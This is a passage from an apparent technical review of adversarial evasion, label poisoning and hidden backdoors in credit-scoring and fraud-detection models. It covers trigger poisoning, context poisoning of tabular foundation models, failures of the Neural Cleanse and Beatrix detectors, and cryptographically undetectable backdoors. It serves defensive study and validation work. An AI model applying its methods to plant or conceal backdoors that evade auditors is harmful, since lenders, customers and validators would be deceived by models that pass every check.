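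The budget also prevents the test from finding attacks that change a category, such as card type. A column for card type can move only from 1 to 0.9 or from 0 to 0.1, and the repair step then restores the category with the largest value, which is always the original one. The feasible changes on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov must therefore have come from numerical fields. A real fraudster, however, could use another type of card.

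Researchers also disagree about which fields are editable. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked three models trained on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They let the applicant change income, loan purpose, postcode, revolving credit balance and the share of the credit limit in use. Applicants usually can't edit the last two on a form, and someone who lowers them by paying off debt really has become a better risk. The attacks could also change income without changing the debt-to-income ratio.

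The damage was moderate by the study's main measure, ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one. Under the worst attack, the ROC AUC of a transformer, a type of neural network, fell from 0.905 to 0.856. But a lender would care much more about the drop in the share of defaulting borrowers that this model caught, from 76% to 51%.

*FraudBench* doesn't state its budgets in money either, so it is hard to tell how large a change an attack would need in practice. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' sample, a tenth of a standard deviation is about $6,200 of annual income or $840 of loan amount. An applicant could easily claim the extra income, though a lender that asks for payslips would notice. The benchmark also uses only three random seeds and a 10% subsample of each dataset. This leaves about ten frauds in each test set for the 2013 card payments, and the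 results for that dataset vary too much between runs to tell us much.

### What this says about tree models

The rule-respecting attack ran only on the neural network, which is a serious gap because boosted trees are a common choice for fraud detection. For the trees, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and does not enforce the rules. On Lending Club, it changed 290 of the trees' decisions, compared with 2,797 of the neural network's.

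Trees may therefore be harder to attack, or Square Attack may be bad at attacking them. The second explanation has some support from the 2013 card payments, where the trees had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, another query-based method. HopSkipJump is slow, so it was tested on only some of the datasets.

The choice of protocol also affects which model looks safest. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best under the unconstrained Square Attack and the trees did worst. Filtering reversed the order, but it also removed most of the attacked records, and the neural network's score was then almost exactly the same as with no attack. The second ranking therefore mostly reflects which model is better at ordinary fraud detection.

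### Testing a bank's overdraft model

Better evidence about tree models comes from a real bank. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested a model that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used for overdraft requests. The model was a random forest that averaged 500 separately trained decision trees and used 46 input features. By 2020 it had processed more than 400,000 requests. The bank approved some overdrafts automatically and sent the model's refusals to an employee, so an attacker who got an automatic approval would avoid human review.

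An attacker could edit 16 of the 46 features. The researchers first tried three standard attacks, including one designed for decision trees. The best changed the model's decision in 80% of cases, but none succeeded once the researchers discarded records that broke the bank's rules.

They then built a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates the best ones, and repeats the process. Its scoring rule rewarded records that came closer to approval, stayed near the original, asked for more money and broke fewer rules. The algorithm started from 4,000 requests that the model had rightly refused and, for 8.45% of them, found valid, approved overdrafts of more than 1,000 currency units. Without the reward for staying near the original, it found no valid records.

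This result is more convincing than most in this field because the model was in use and the records obeyed the bank's rules. But the attack needed the model's estimated probability for every candidate. It used 40 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, or about 400,000 evaluations for each starting request. No customer could send a bank that many overdraft requests, but an insider or someone with a good copy of the model could run such a search.

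The bank's data are confidential. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) later developed gradient and search attacks that respect such rules and tested them on the public Lending Club data.

### Attacks on card-fraud models

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack designed for one fraud model also works on another. Using the 2013 card payments, they attacked a logistic regression to which they had white-box access. A one-step gradient attack reduced the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. They then gave the 36 altered records that had fooled the regression to a random forest that the attack had not used, and it misclassified 34 of them.

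Transfer of this kind would let an outsider attack a secret model, so the result is important if it holds for real payments. However, 28 of the dataset's 30 features are anonymised mixtures of the original fields. The attack moved each of them by 2.2, and nobody except the dataset's creators can tell what payment, if any, would produce those numbers. Fok and colleagues didn't check whether real payments could produce the altered records, so a card thief may not be able to use the weaknesses that the study shows the two models share.

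Fraud models also calculate many of their inputs, such as the number of payments in the past hour, from a customer's recent activity. A thief who splits one payment of 900 into three of 300 lowers the amount of each payment but raises the count. In a paper on adversarial training from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Melo and colleagues (2023) change the raw fields and then recalculate the features that depend on them. This is a more realistic test than editing those features directly.

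There is still little research on this subject. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which trains an attacker by trial and error, identifies only a few earlier studies of attacks on card-fraud detection. The main studies all targeted the same detection system.

### Lowering an accounting-fraud score

Companies can also alter the inputs to models that others use to judge them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) studies the M-score, a public formula that investors and regulators have used for decades to look for manipulated accounts. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios, and a score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. Because the formula is fully transparent, a company can calculate exactly how any entry in its accounts would affect its score.

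The simulated attack aimed to raise earnings per share and lower the M-score. These goals conflict because one of the eight ratios in the M-score measures how far reported profit exceeds the cash the business brought in, so reporting profit without matching cash tends to raise the score. The accounts also have to balance, so the attack could use only changes that accountants and a lawyer considered realistic, such as moving an expense from one category to another.

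The data covered 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. An attack aimed only at earnings achieved both goals in 9–13% of reports. A better method, which focused at each step on the goal that was further behind, achieved both in 49–66%, depending on how much each entry could change. The altered accounts often did well on a second fraud score, even though the attack had ignored it. In 27–37% of reports, all three measures moved the way the attacker wanted.

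These figures call for caution because the study counted any fall in the M-score as a success, even if the score stayed above −1.78 and the company still looked suspicious. The abstract also mentions earnings increases of 100–200%, while the averages were 33–58%. The study divides each change by the average size of the old and new values, so the maximum is 200%, and any change from a loss to a profit, however small, counts as 200%.

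### Training on attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered records with the correct labels to the training data and retrain the model. In *FraudBench*, this raised the neural network's PR-AUC under the strictest attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. It didn't help on the 2013 card payments.

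Clipping extreme values did not work as a defence. Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit. An attack that moves a field by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely reaches the limit, so clipping left the Lending Club score at 0.105. It made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, perhaps because unusual but genuine values help to identify fraud.

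At the Luxembourg bank, Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on 4,000 successful attacks. They then repeated their search from 4,000 new requests and found no successful attacks. That is encouraging, but they didn't test an attacker who adapts to the retrained model.

Niewzwaag and colleagues examined how far such protection extends by training each model against one kind of attack and testing it against the others. Training on one gradient attack protected well against another but did almost nothing against random corruption, which pushes some fields to their highest or lowest values. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered loans.

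Some of the gains look too good, because manipulated applications shouldn't be easier to judge than honest ones. The transformer had a ROC AUC of 0.905 on honest loans, but after training on a gradient attack it reached 0.980 on attacked ones. The researchers attribute this to the attack shifting fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Real applicants would lie by varying amounts. The attack also seems to have altered only the records of borrowers who defaulted, so any sign of alteration revealed the default.

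### Why an attribution report looks normal

None of these studies checked whether explanation tools would have revealed the weaknesses, but a simple example suggests that an ordinary report would not. Suppose a lender uses a logistic regression, in which F, the total inside the probability formula given earlier, is a weighted sum of standardised fields. Missed payments have a weight of 1, and the applicant supplies twenty other fields with a weight of 0.1 each. If the fields are normally distributed, the average absolute attributions are

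missed payments: 1 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

each of the twenty fields: 0.1 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.08.

The report ranks missed payments first, by a factor of ten, and a validator would probably be pleased that the model relies on something the applicant can't edit. Suppose an applicant has an 8.4% estimated risk of default and the lender refuses anyone at 8% or above. If the applicant shifts all twenty fields by a tenth of a standard deviation in the helpful direction, F falls by 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2. The estimate drops to 7.0% and the lender approves the loan. The attributions were correct, but the report listed the twenty small effects separately and didn't show how far an attacker could lower the estimate by combining them.

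Here the validator could find the problem by adding up the weights of the editable fields. That doesn't work for a neural network or a forest, where the effect of a change depends on the rest of the record. Linked fields make the problem harder to find, because SHAP's usual way of filling in omitted fields can pair a loan amount with an instalment that doesn't match it.

An attribution report would be more useful if it also listed who controls each field. A validator could then see that the Lending Club model depends heavily on information borrowers report themselves and that the IEEE-CIS model doesn't. This would help the validator decide which model to attack first in testing, though only a search can find the altered records that get through. Attackers can also use attributions to choose which fields to alter.

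### Attacks outside the laboratory

People give financial models false information. Applicants overstate their income, and the 402 companies in Raff and colleagues' data falsified their accounts without using an optimisation algorithm. Zeng and colleagues cite a figure of $33.41 billion for worldwide card fraud losses in 2024. But none of these studies documents anyone using an adversarial search against a live credit or fraud model. The closest is the Luxembourg test, in which the attackers were researchers working with the bank. Niewzwaag and colleagues say that their attacks are stylised and leave out the incentives and identity checks that shape real borrower fraud.

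The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If one succeeded against a credit model, the lender would see a valid application and, later, a default that looked like any other. Other checks may also stop an attack that fools the model. Raff and colleagues point out that auditors, journalists and investors also catch accounting fraud, and a lender can ask for proof of income.

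Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that when the bank's original model approves an overdraft and the adversarially trained one refuses it, the request is likely to be an attack. They mention that a check of the bank's historical data gave "remarkable results for the last year", but they don't say what it found.

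## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Corrupting training data once can introduce errors into every model trained on that data, whereas an evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and has to succeed again with every application. Credit and fraud models learn mainly from tables of past cases, although attackers can poison text too. Each row has a label, the outcome the model should predict.

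### Where labels come from

Lenders track a loan's repayments, often for a year or more, and label the loan as defaulted if the borrower falls far enough behind, commonly by 90 days. Card-fraud labels come mostly from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. Investigators also review suspicious payments or insurance claims and label each one as fraudulent or honest.

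Labels can be wrong without any attack. A customer may dispute a purchase they did make, and undetected fraud stays labeled "honest". Investigators mostly see cases the current model has flagged, so the undetected frauds tend to be the kinds the model already misses. Refused loan applicants have no label because they have no loan to repay.

A customer can influence a handful of labels by repaying loans or disputing payments. A dishonest investigator could corrupt hundreds by closing cases wrongly. A broker, debt collector or data vendor that reports outcomes in bulk could alter thousands, and an intruder with write access to the database could alter any label. The lender can check some labels against payments into its own accounts, so it should be most suspicious of outcomes that only an outside party has reported.

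Retraining then carries the false labels into the model. If the lender with 200,000 past loans retrains every quarter on the last three years of finished loans, it uses each false label to train twelve successive versions. Going back to an older version removes the effect only until the next retraining, unless someone finds and removes the bad rows first. The model's own decisions can also keep an error from being corrected. If poisoning makes the model reject a group of good customers, the lender gets no repayment records from them that would reveal the mistake.

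The survey by Zeng and colleagues covers attacks that use repeated retraining to shift a fraud or credit model's decisions gradually. A validator who compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss the shift. A loss of 0.2 percentage points of accuracy per quarter looks like noise, but it adds up to 2.4 points over three years. Comparing every version with the same old model, on cases with verified labels, would reveal the total loss.

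### Broad damage

Poisoning is easiest to notice when it makes a model worse at everything. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest to find fraud among one million insurance claims, first with the original labels and then after flipping 5% of them. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. Recall, the share of frauds the model caught, fell from 88% to 47%. The share of honest claims wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%, and the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent fell from 79% to 38%.

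The figures for the poisoned model can't all be right. Recall of 47%, false alarms on 2.8% of honest claims and 38% correct flags fit together only if about 3.5% of claims are fraudulent. Accuracy would then be

0.035 × 0.47 + 0.965 × 0.972 ≈ 0.95,

which is far above 74.5%.

The paper also describes the attack in two different ways. In one passage, the researchers flip 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, or 50,000 in total. In another, they flip 5% of the fraud labels alone, which would be only about 1,750 if 3.5% of claims are fraudulent. Severe damage is more plausible in the first version, which would put about 48,000 honest claims into the fraud class, more than the number of real frauds. The paper also describes poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If the experiment was run that way, some test labels were wrong too, and some of the measured "errors"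 were correct predictions.

If these figures are even roughly right, ordinary monitoring would detect the damage. For every 100,000 honest claims, investigators would receive 2,800 false alarms instead of 500, and they would probably complain within weeks. The abstract says anomaly detection and adversarial training restored 15–20% of accuracy on average, but the results don't include a model with either defense.

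*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested two models on network traffic and found that both were still right more than 99% of the time with 5% of the labels flipped. At 20%, one still had 98.9% accuracy on the main dataset, while the other fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs. The datasets are unusually easy, which probably helped the models tolerate wrong labels. The damage from a given share of false labels depends on the data and the model.

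### Errors aimed at one group

An attacker who wants a particular group of customers approved needs far fewer false labels. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 200,000 past loans went to self-employed drivers, and 300 of them defaulted. A broker who reports 200 of those defaults as repaid changes only 0.1% of the labels in the file, but lowers the group's apparent default rate from 15% to 5%, below the lender's 8% limit.

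The lender's overall accuracy would hardly change, and held-out loans from the same file would show the same false 5%. The lender would find the error if it compared predicted and actual defaults for this group on new loans, unless the broker also reported those outcomes. The broker needs no trigger, because the false rate benefits every driver who applies, including honest ones who have never heard of the broker.

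### Backdoors in tabular models

In a backdoor attack by poisoning, the attacker puts a trigger T into a small share of the training rows, usually with the label they want. A successful backdoor satisfies two conditions:

f(x) ≈ the clean model's output, for ordinary cases x

f(T(x)) = the attacker's chosen output, for nearly every case x.

Because of the first condition, test scores and routine monitoring look normal.

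A model can learn a rule from 1% of its data, even though scattered wrong labels on 5% can leave it nearly unchanged, because the rows with a trigger all have the same label. Scattered false labels are mixed with the true labels of similar cases, so flipping 5 labels among 100 similar loans moves the group's default rate by at most 5 percentage points. But if 2,000 of 200,000 loans share a combination of values that occurs nowhere else, and all are labeled "repaid", a model can fit them better by learning that combination, without fitting the other 198,000 any worse.

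*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, by Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), was an early broad study of this problem. They tested three neural networks designed for tables, along with boosted trees and another type of network. One of their four main public datasets contained 589,000 loans with 68 features. Poisoning 3% of the rows made the attack succeed nearly 100% of the time in almost every combination of model and dataset, even when the trigger was a single feature. Accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed.

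The single-feature triggers used values outside the normal range, which a basic data check would reject. Triggers made of three ordinary values also reached nearly 100% success in most tests, with at most 3% of rows poisoned. In one test on forest data, 37 poisoned rows were enough. The share of rows that had to be poisoned could vary twentyfold depending on which feature carried the trigger, so no single threshold would be safe for all of a lender's models.

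Pleiter and colleagues also tried poisoning only rows that already had the label they wanted. This succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, though on the loan data it needed about twice as many poisoned rows. A lender that checked the labels against payment records would find nothing wrong, because every label in the poisoned file is true.

### What CatBack found

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested triggers that could include categories, such as occupation, as well as numbers. They tested boosted trees and three neural networks on five public datasets, with 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the rows poisoned. The table gives the range across models and target classes when 1% of rows were poisoned.

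| Dataset and task | Rows | Attack success | Accuracy, no backdoor | Accuracy, with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income from census records | 32,561 | 82.6–99.1% | 85.2–86.4% | 85.1–86.5% |
| Bank Marketing: response to a bank's phone campaign | 11,162 | 84.7–98.5% | 81.8–87.0% | 83.7–86.6% |
| Card payments, 2013: fraud | 284,807 | 99.7–99.99% | 99.87–99.95% | 99.85–99.96% |
| Forest Cover Type: vegetation | 588,892 | 99.9–100% | 94.6–96.9% | 92.2–98.7% |
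| HIGGS: particle physics | 11,000,000 | 94.9–100% | 76.2–79.9% | 77.4–84.0% |

The range for Bank Marketing excludes one reported value of 10%. This is probably a misprint for 100%, since the same model's result was 100% at each higher poisoning rate.

The result for boosted trees matters most to lenders. Tajalli and colleagues used a neural network to choose the trigger, then trained the trees on the poisoned data, and the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. They also uploaded datasets with 2% of the rows poisoned to Google's automated training service, Vertex AI. The attack succeeded 97–100% of the time there, and the service gave no warning about the data or the model.

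Attack success rates for card payments have to be compared with how often a clean model would give the same answer. *CatBack* reports success of about 99.86% for several models when the attacker's goal is to have a fraudulent payment classified as legitimate. But the dataset contains only about 500 frauds, and a single failure among them would lower the rate to 99.8%, so the researchers must have counted legitimate payments as well. A clean model that catches four fifths of the frauds would also classify 99.86% of all payments as legitimate, so this figure is not evidence that the backdoor lets fraud through.

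In the other direction, the evidence is strong. Triggered payments received the answer "fraud" more than 99% of the time, and a clean model would almost never give that answer. Such a backdoor could block a rival's customers or flood investigators with false alarms. It would be easy to avoid this confusion by reporting

P(f(T(x)) = target) − P(f(x) = target),

the increase caused by the trigger, and counting only cases that the attacker would want to change.

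In most of these experiments, the attacker had access to the whole training set. When Tajalli and colleagues restricted the attacker to 10% of it, the attack's success rate stayed at 88% or higher on four datasets but fell to between 52% and 83% on Bank Marketing. For the lender with 200,000 loans, poisoning 1% means altering 2,000 rows. An individual borrower couldn't do that, but a large broker, a data vendor or a firm that trains the model could.

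### Poison in the example rows

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, have already learned from a large collection of tables and don't need retraining for each task. At prediction time, the user supplies the case to be judged and a few thousand labelled rows, called the context. The model works out the pattern from those rows without changing its parameters. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by altering the context, without touching the model.

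*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested this kind of poisoning in 2026 on two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, using 2,000 context rows. On the main dataset, ten poisoned rows made them classify 95.9% and 99.7% of triggered attack traffic as harmless, respectively. With 40 poisoned rows, both reached 100%. Even with 400, both still classified more than 99.8% of ordinary cases correctly.

A range check would catch some of the triggers, such as one that set features to ten standard deviations above their mean. The researchers also tried smaller changes but did not report separate success rates for them. The attack never succeeded against boosted trees, but only because the researchers trained them on clean data. *CatBack* shows that trees are vulnerable when their own training data is poisoned.

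An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context did no measurable damage, even when choosing 20% of them. The researchers tested only one selection method, which favoured rows close to the opposite class. Still, the result suggests that a bank should put more effort into preventing altered or invented rows than into controlling how staff select real ones.

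A bank that used such a model for credit would need to treat the context as part of the model. A validator who checked only that the model file hadn't changed since approval could miss an attack that took effect through the context that morning. But the backdoor is quicker to remove than one in a trained model, because the bank only has to replace the bad rows, and staff can realistically trace the origin of 2,000 rows. The study recommends checks of this kind but did not test any defence.

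### Neural Cleanse gives every two-class model the same score

If accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, a validator may turn to a detector built for the purpose. One of the best known is the 2019 method of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would send inputs from every other class there. A trigger acts as a shortcut, so the class that the attacker chose should need an unusually small change. If L is the list of these sizes, one for each class, the detector computes

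anomaly index = |min(L) − median(L)| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 suggests a backdoor.

Credit and fraud models usually have just two classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that the detector can't work for them. Call the two sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is (a + b)/2, and both lie (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is therefore also (b − a)/2, which cancels:

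anomaly index = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

The index would still be 0.67 if a change of 0.01 were enough to get any applicant approved and a change of 100 were needed to get one refused. A bank's loan model would therefore pass Neural Cleanse every time, whether or not it contained a hidden trigger.

This changes how to read *CatBack*'s claim that its attack always evaded Neural Cleanse. Four of the five datasets have two classes. For these, the paper reports 24 scores, half from clean models and half from backdoored ones, and 23 lie between 0.66 and 0.69. Only the forest data, which has seven classes, properly tested the detector. It missed the backdoor in all three neural networks trained on that data, and the highest score, 1.91, came from a clean model. These results are evidence against using the detector on tabular data, but they come from a single dataset.

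Pleiter and colleagues also mention the two-class problem and point to a later detector that addresses it. They tried a simpler search, testing the possible values of each feature to see whether any pushed most predictions to one class. A clean model can behave this way too. In the loan data, changing one important feature to a particular value sent over 90% of predictions to the same class. Any credit model that relies heavily on missed payments will show the same pattern for good reasons.

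### Beatrix and the same constant

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a trigger. It is based on the idea that an input with a trigger may get the same answer as a normal member of a class but produce a different pattern inside the network. Beatrix measures this pattern by multiplying the activations of pairs of internal features, which shows which features tend to be active together. It then compares the input's pattern with those of clean examples from the class the model assigned to it.

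Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1% on images whose triggers varied from one picture to the next, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. But the validator needs white-box access and a small set of clean cases, and may have neither when a vendor keeps its model secret.

*CatBack* reports that Beatrix also failed to detect any of its backdoors. The test compares the logarithm of an anomaly score with a threshold of 2, and most of the results are −0.3938. This is the natural logarithm of 0.6745, so it is almost certainly the same constant as before. It appears in 11 of the 12 results for two-class datasets, where the class-level score seems to have been unable to exceed the threshold, whatever the model contained.

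Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix mainly to judge single inputs as they arrive, but *CatBack* reports only its scores for whole classes. Beatrix might still recognise a triggered loan application, and a bank with a neural network could test that. No detector could rule out every backdoor, though, because theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can detect some backdoors.

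### Other defences and their costs

Spectral Signatures is a defence that uses the model to look for poisoned rows in the training data. The defender runs every training row through the network, records the activity of a late layer, and finds the direction in which this activity varies most. Poisoned rows often lie together at one end. Spectral Signatures worked best of the three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tried, separating poisoned from clean rows in most cases, but it mostly stopped working when they made the trigger look more like the target class.

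The defence also failed in more than 75% of the tests in *CatBack*, even though the researchers gave it the true share of poisoned rows, which a bank would not know. Following its usual rule, it removed one and a half times as many rows as were poisoned. In most tests, about as many of the removed rows came from the other classes as from the target class, so a bank would lose good data and still have the backdoor.

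Fine-Pruning repairs a poisoned model without identifying the poisoned data. The defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, then briefly trains the remaining network on more clean data. With this method, Pleiter and colleagues reduced attack success on forest data from 99.7% to 4.2%, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. They used about 20,000 clean rows and removed half the neurons in the layers they pruned. They knew when to stop because they had planted the trigger themselves, whereas a bank would not know the trigger and would have to guess.

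In *CatBack*, Fine-Pruning with 90% of neurons removed had uneven results. Attack success fell to 0.15% with no loss of accuracy for one network trained on card payments, but was still 91% for another network trained on the same data. Fine-Pruning also applies only to neural networks, so it doesn't help with boosted trees.

General-purpose outlier detection did badly. Isolation Forest, a common method for finding unusual records, flagged 520 rows in the Adult data but missed all 520 poisoned ones. Random choice would have found about ten, so the poisoned rows must have looked more ordinary than the average clean row. A second method, DBSCAN, found 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean rows, more than half of all clean rows.

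Tajalli and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining as a partial remedy, because backdoors may fade as the data change. They shifted a quarter of the columns in part of the training data and retrained two networks. On the Adult data, attack success fell to 19% for one network but remained at 99% for the other. On forest data, the figures were 24% and 92%. A bank can't count on retraining to remove a backdoor, especially if the poisoned rows are still in the training data.

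### Auditing the labels

Another approach is to look for suspicious labels before training. The simplest audit compares each case i with its k most similar cases and computes

d(i) = the share of those k cases that have a different label from i.

A high d(i) suggests a false label, but Dey and Islam (2026) show in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that the usual way of measuring similarity can ruin the audit's result.

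Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker changed 3% of the labels and none of the pictures, and the resulting model classified 99.7% of trucks with a trigger as deer. Many defences measure similarity inside a model trained on the suspect labels, but that model has already learned to treat the mislabelled pictures as members of their false class, so they no longer stand out. In a test with dogs labelled as cats, an audit of this kind ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one only 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance. When Dey and Islam measured similarity with a public image model that had never seen the labels, the figure rose to 96.7%.

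The researchers then deleted suspicious pictures, retrained the model and measured the attack again. SPECTRE, in the table below, is an earlier defence that searches inside the poisoned model. The prototype audit uses the public image model to compare each picture with the average of each class.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
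| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype audit was better on every measure, though about a quarter of the dog-to-cat attack survived. A clean model also mistakes about 6% of these dogs for cats. To catch 90% of the false truck labels, the audit had to delete 69 correctly labelled pictures, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE. The audit and one retraining took 8% more computing time than training the model once, while SPECTRE needed two full training runs.

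However, the prototype audit, which performed best, was also the easiest to evade. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose labels that this audit would accept, it found only 1.4% of the false labels in the dog-to-cat test, while the simpler comparison with neighbours found 58.5% of them. A good detection score also didn't guarantee a safer model. One established method scored slightly higher than the prototype audit on the dog-to-cat labels, but after deletion and retraining, attack success was still 67%, compared with 26% for the prototype audit.

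This kind of audit would be difficult to apply to credit data because two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, whereas a photograph's content determines its correct label. Among borrowers with a 15% risk of default, a genuine default has a different label from about 85% of its neighbours, while a default falsely marked as repaid differs from only 15%. An audit that deleted the rows that differed most from their neighbours would remove the true defaults and keep the broker's false labels.

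Lenders also have no obvious equivalent of the public image model. They could measure similarity using a model trained on loans from before a doubtful supplier joined, but neither Dey and Islam nor the tabular studies tested this. Comparing the outcomes that different suppliers report for similar borrowers would probably be more useful than examining loans one at a time. In the earlier example, if the broker had handled most of the group, a driver's loan from the broker would seem to carry a third of the risk of the same loan from elsewhere.

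### How well public datasets stand in for a bank's own

The tabular studies rely on a few public datasets. Some contain financial records, but others describe forests or particle collisions. This variety helps show that a weakness is general. If boosted trees learn a planted rule from census records, card payments and physics data, a bank has little reason to think its own trees would not learn one.

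The exact percentages transfer much less well. *CatBack* keeps each value within its own field's range but doesn't enforce rules between fields, such as the link between a loan and its instalment, so a bank's ordinary data checks might reject some of the poisoned rows. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a table row is, and argue that a good one would have to consider relations between fields. The public datasets are also fixed files, whereas a bank's labels arrive late and from several sources, and they change with the economy.

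Some of these differences could help an attacker. On the loan data in Pleiter and colleagues' study, clean models were right only 66–67% of the time, because default is hard to predict. A planted rule that always predicts repayment could be the most reliable pattern in such data. A bank may also buy data from several suppliers and have no clean copy to compare it with.

Zeng and colleagues note that researchers often can't reproduce banks' results because the data are confidential, and that many defences have been tested only on simplified benchmarks. Most of the published failures of Neural Cleanse and Beatrix come from two-class tests in which these defences could not have succeeded. A bank could get better evidence by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of its own training file and seeing which of its checks detect it.

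## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that no practical test can detect some backdoors. The paper begins with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on past applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it turn any application into a nearly identical one that the classifier approves. The company can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers, for example, how to change the last few digits of the loan amount.

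The earlier backdoor that rewarded amounts ending in 37 is a crude version of this, because the same digits work for every applicant. A better-hidden backdoor would require different digits for each application, and only someone with the key could work them out.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

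|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.

The test A outputs 1 when it flags a model as backdoored. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter similar to the length of a key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of n. If an efficient test flags 3% of honestly trained models, it will also flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones.

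A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with a complete description of the model, including every weight. Both terms describe the validator's access, since the attacker built the model and knows everything about it.

SHAP and LIME are efficient procedures that query a model, so black-box undetectability applies to them too. A validator could compute as many explanations as time allowed and still be unable to tell the two models apart, unless they already had an application containing the trigger.

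### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

To build a backdoor, the supplier treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the low-order digits, as a possible signature. The model then works as follows:

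h̃(x) = the decision the supplier has written into the message, if the signature is valid

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise.

Honest applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the two models agree on every case the bank will test. To find a case where they differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this construction works for any kind of model, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

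The backdoor is also hard to copy. A fraudster who bought a thousand altered applications from the supplier could not use them to make another altered application. Further training may not remove the backdoor. A bank might fine-tune a neural network on its own loans, but none of those loans will contain a valid signature, so in most versions the part of the network that checks signatures has a gradient of zero and doesn't change.

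But this backdoor is only black-box undetectable. A validator who can inspect the model's internals may notice that it contains a signature check, which a credit model doesn't need. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check can fit into a four-layer neural network, where it might look more natural, but they don't prove that it would go unnoticed.

The application also needs enough room for a signature. Common schemes use several hundred bits, but the five fields that applicants fill in for the hypothetical loan model hold perhaps 70. A signature would fit more easily into a scanned document, a free-text field or a long payment history. A simpler version replaces the signature with a secret code of n yes-or-no conditions, which a random application satisfies with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 30, a validator who tried a million random applications would have about a one in a thousand chance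 of triggering the backdoor. Anyone who reads the model can learn the code, so this version is easier to copy.

### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain networks with one hidden layer. One kind uses random Fourier features. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights g and the shift b are random numbers that stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights, which combine the hidden units into a decision.

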